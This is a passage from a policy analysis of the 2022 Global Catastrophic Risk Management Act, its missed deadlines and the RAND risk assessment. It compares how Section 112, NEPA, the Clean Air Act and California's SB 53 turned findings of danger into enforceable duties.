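Only the assessment has a fixed deadline. The strategy has none, and the deadlines for the exercise and the final report depend on the strategy, so they never take effect if FEMA never writes it. Section 112 had the same weakness, because its time limit also did not start until the agency acted. The Act sets demanding requirements for the strategy's content. Officials must assume that power, water and communications have failed, that state governments are largely out of action and that the military is too busy to help. The Act also states that it gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate the assessments and reports.

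An earlier version of the bill, published by the U.S. Congress, would have required the president to set up a committee on global catastrophic risk within 90 days. *Senate Report 117-254* explains that the committee would also have reported on whether the government's plans to keep operating were adequate for each risk. The enacted law has no such committee and instead requires the two officials to coordinate with a long list of departments, all of which have other responsibilities.

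The assessment was due on December 23, 2023. Homeland Security asked a research center run by RAND to support the work, and RAND's *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) announced the result on October 31, 2024, about ten months after the deadline. It is unclear whether the department ever sent Congress its own report.

*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) examined six hazards and concluded that the overall risk had been rising. The quality of its evidence varied enormously.

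| Hazard | Estimated likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supervolcano | About once in 15,000 years | Geological records, with gaps |
| Asteroid or comet about 3 km across | About once in 10 million years | Records of past impacts; astronomical observations |
| Nuclear war | From negligible to more than 80% this century | Direct effects well understood, indirect ones less so |
| AI | No figure; "deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modeling |

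The Act had asked for the combined risk over the next thirty years. For supervolcanoes, an average of one eruption every 15,000 years gives a risk of 0.2 percent over that period. There was no comparable rate for AI. The assessment has a section called "Why We Do Not Focus on Probabilities", which is a reasonable position for researchers but an awkward one given what Congress had asked for.

AI was also an awkward subject for a law about emergency planning. Willis and colleagues listed ways to make an AI catastrophe less likely, including a pause in development until safety protocols exist. But they wrote that the "response and recovery" category did not apply to AI because the possible pathways and outcomes were too uncertain. They recommended that governments develop plans once a risk assessment has adequate evidence behind it, a condition that, by their own account, AI did not meet.

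A good deal has happened since October 2024, including the hacks of 2026. But the Act does not require another assessment until December 2033.

It seems to have led to little else so far. FEMA does not appear to have published the strategy or held the exercise, and it has had other problems. *FEMA's future looks clearer. Disaster aid is still uncertain* (Brown, 2026) describes an agency rebuilding after a year of upheaval. *A Redefinition of "Emergency Management" Could Upend FEMA's Mission* (Gardner, 2026) reports that a September memo from FEMA's administrator essentially redefined the agency's field. The same RAND center has continued to work on the subject. *What Makes Catastrophic Incidents Different?* (Roberts, 2026) offers emergency managers eight factors for spotting a potential catastrophe early, which may be useful but are not binding.

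Congress is now considering duties for AI developers, but there is little sign that the 2022 Act prompted this. The June draft of *The Great American AI Act* (2026) has its own definitions, and the one for "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" refers to the anticipated benefits of frontier AI. If its drafters learned from an older law, it may have been section 112, which left no obvious room to consider benefits.

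### Plaintiffs, deadlines, agencies and shocks

The table compares the four laws with SB 53.

| Law | Who could sue | Deadline or default rule | Agency capacity | Later shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 112, 1970–1990 | Any citizen, over a missed deadline | Deadlines, but only after the EPA listed a substance | Expert staff, with a standard they could not apply literally | Bhopal, 1984 |
| Clean Air Act and carbon dioxide | States and others who could show harm | None for deciding whether to regulate | Expert staff with power to write rules | No single event |
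| NEPA | People a project would affect | The project waits until the statement is adequate | Weak at first; agencies hired specialists | None needed |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act | Probably nobody | One fixed date, for the assessment | Little spare capacity; no new powers | None on the scale it describes |
| SB 53 | The Attorney General, and whistleblowers over retaliation | Reporting deadlines; no default safety rule | Some expertise; no power to write safety rules | The 2026 hacks |

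Outside plaintiffs seem to have mattered most. In each of the three environmental cases, the government did much of its early work because someone sued it. Under the 2022 Act, a plaintiff would have to show a personal injury, which would be difficult if the complaint were about a late report on supervolcanoes. SB 53 is closer to the 2022 Act on this point, since outsiders who think a company has violated its framework can only complain to the Attorney General.

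Section 112 shows that a right to sue is not enough by itself. Citizens could enforce its deadlines, but it was much harder to make the EPA list a pollutant, which triggered them. SB 53's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents has a similar flaw, since the Hugging Face hack never triggered it. The duty to publish a framework is better designed, because it applies without anyone having to list or declare anything.

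SB 53 lacks a default, which was responsible for much of the 1990 law's effect. Suppose California required every large developer to set a specific limit on how much help its models may give with biological weapons, and applied the strictest limit published by any competitor to a company that failed to set one. Developers would then have a strong reason to avoid vague frameworks. The state would not have to decide how much risk is acceptable, just as the EPA did not have to when it based its standards on the cleanest plants. The leading companies might respond by publishing weaker limits, so the rule would need some protection against that.

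The 2026 hacks put pressure on California legislators early. They introduced AB 1 within five months of the attack on Hugging Face, while Congress enacted the new section 112 six years after Bhopal. But the pressure may not last as long as it did after Bhopal, which killed thousands of people, because the hacks killed nobody.

These four cases don't show how likely SB 53 is to lead to stronger legal duties. Which of them count as successes is a matter of judgment, because NEPA's paperwork became a strong duty while its declaration did not, and the carbon dioxide rules lasted for years before the EPA repealed them. If two of the four count as successes, and the four were a random sample of such laws, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 7 to 93 percent. But the sample isn't random, since two of the cases come from the same statute and three became famous through decades of litigation.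 A fair sample would also include the many findings of danger Congress has enacted that no court ever considered.
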